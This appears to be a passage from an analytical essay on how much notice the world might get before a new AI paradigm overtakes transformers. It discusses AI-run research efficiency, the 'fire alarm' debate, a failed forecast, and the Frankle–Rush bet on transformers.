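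The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. The critic who argued most fully for a slower transition expected it to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. Byrnes's range is zero to two years. Both ranges include a transition of about a year, which would give most legislatures too little time to respond.

### AI systems that choose the experiments

Under either view, AI systems could shorten the notice by doing the research themselves. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently a model chooses experiments and learns from the results, which is one of the skills this would require. They used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training text and fine-tuning. The model under test decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing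 on one H100 chip. The standard for each task was the best attempt by a human expert, and 24 experts took part across the eight tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, so 32 attempts by the model could be run for the price of one by an expert.

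Models are getting much faster at reaching a given score, but the best score they can reach is rising no faster than before. Relative to the experts' results, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The best score probably matters more than speed for discovering a new paradigm.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 submissions with the published literature. Most used known recipes or combined known parts. None contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The tasks may have rewarded careful combination, in which case the results are only weak evidence about whether a model could invent something, such as a new paradigm, when it needed to.

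The tasks also leave out choosing a worthwhile problem, and they provide a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. If Byrnes is right, researchers would lack a reliable score, because a brain-like learner would score badly until late in its development. AI systems doing research by following a score would then be more likely to refine the leading paradigm than to discover its replacement. They might also mistake luck for progress. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the best human experts measured the noise first and ignored gains smaller than it.

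Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of the trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development. The chance that better research judgement alone would make progress speed up indefinitely rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations, and the calculation assumes that skills they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast. This is a reason to expect less notice of rapid AI progress in general, but it doesn't indicate whether that progress would come from a new paradigm.

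### Whether experts would recognise the sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a clear sign might not be enough. He described an experiment in which people were answering a questionnaire when smoke began to fill the room. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone learns at once that it is acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky thinks no result in AI will have that effect, because respected experts will still disagree about what the result means.

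Yudkowsky added that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. In early 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought uranium had only about a 10% chance of sustaining a chain reaction, but he built the first reactor in 1942. Yudkowsky suggests that researchers judge how far off a solution is by how difficult the problem feels with their present tools, and it can feel very difficult until shortly before someone solves it.

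Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that people often act on dangers without anything like a fire alarm. As with climate change, evidence builds up, some people take it seriously before others, and public argument persuades more people. Fermi's case also supports a more hopeful interpretation than Yudkowsky's. By the spring of 1939, Fermi and his colleague Leo Szilard had each helped show that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. An inexpensive experiment had settled much of the disagreement more than three years before the reactor ran. The equivalent for a new AI method would be an independent test at several scales, which could persuade experts who did not trust their own intuition.

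People who try to act before experts agree will also raise false alarms. In mid-2025, the forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* gave a 75% chance that a small model of a new kind would match GPT-4 at language before February 2026. Its leading candidate was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had just done well on grid puzzles. Sceptics replied that nobody had shown the method working on language, and a prediction market put the chance of a similar outcome at about 10%. The sceptics were right. Sapient, the model's developer, later built a language version, as the post expected, but it scored 60.7% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with GPT-4's 86%.

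The post was still unusually useful because it gave a date, a probability and a standard for success. Most warnings about new paradigms are too vague to judge as right or wrong, which is one reason nobody knows how often they turn out to be right.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two computer scientists, made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most benchmarked language-processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet that it wouldn't. These terms come from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market based on their bet. The bet was still open in early December 2026.

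The Manifold market stood at 64% in April 2026. A 2024 question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks whether transformers will lead on most language benchmarks on the same date. It stood at 90% in 2025, with only 16 forecasters. The Manifold proposition should be at least as likely to come true, since it covers all transformer-like models, including transformers, yet its forecast is lower. The forecasts come from different dates and small groups, and neither deserves much weight.

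The evidence favours Frankle. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed the alternatives to see whether pure-attention transformers might soon lose their dominance. According to Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, they found no non-transformer among the top ten models on major benchmarks. The main uncertainty is whether "transformer-like" includes hybrids. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) reports that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, and Kimi K3 is a hybrid. Frankle should win easily if hybrids count. Otherwise, the judges will have trouble deciding, because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their designs.

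Neither outcome of the bet would settle how much notice to expect. Byrnes and his critics would both expect a transformer-like model to lead in January 2027, so a win for Frankle should hardly change anyone's mind. The bet also covers only architecture, so Frankle could win even if a change in how models learn transformed the field. One trader on Manifold stopped betting against transformers after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

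### Observations that would favour each side

| Point in dispute | Evidence for short notice | Evidence for long notice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether early versions are useful | A method keeps improving on small problems but adds nothing when developers combine it with a language model | A combined system beats ordinary language models, and its lead grows over several releases |
| Compute for the first capable version | A system trained without human text learns language and unfamiliar tasks on a few chips | The first such system needs a large cluster, and later ones gradually need less |
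| Speed through the human range | One training run goes from beginner to expert on many unrelated tasks | Successive systems take years to get from useful to expert |
| Limits of language models | They still can't build on their own discoveries over months of work | They learn continually in use, which removes much of the reason to expect a separate paradigm |
| AI-run research | An AI system invents a new learning method without a clear score to guide it | AI systems mainly refine existing methods |

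Much of the evidence for long notice could appear years before a new paradigm overtakes the leading one. The strongest evidence for short notice, such as a single run that goes from beginner to expert, would appear only when the transition was nearly over. An observer therefore can't wait to see which kind of evidence appears before choosing between the two views.

A lack of convincing signs is also only partly reassuring. Suppose an observer gives a 5% chance of an overtaking within two years and considers the two views equally likely. If the long-notice view is right, an overtaking that close would already have produced convincing signs. Seeing none rules out the half of the risk that comes from that view and lowers the chance to about 2.6%. More searching would hardly lower it further, because the remaining risk comes from the other view, under which there would be no convincing signs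 to find.
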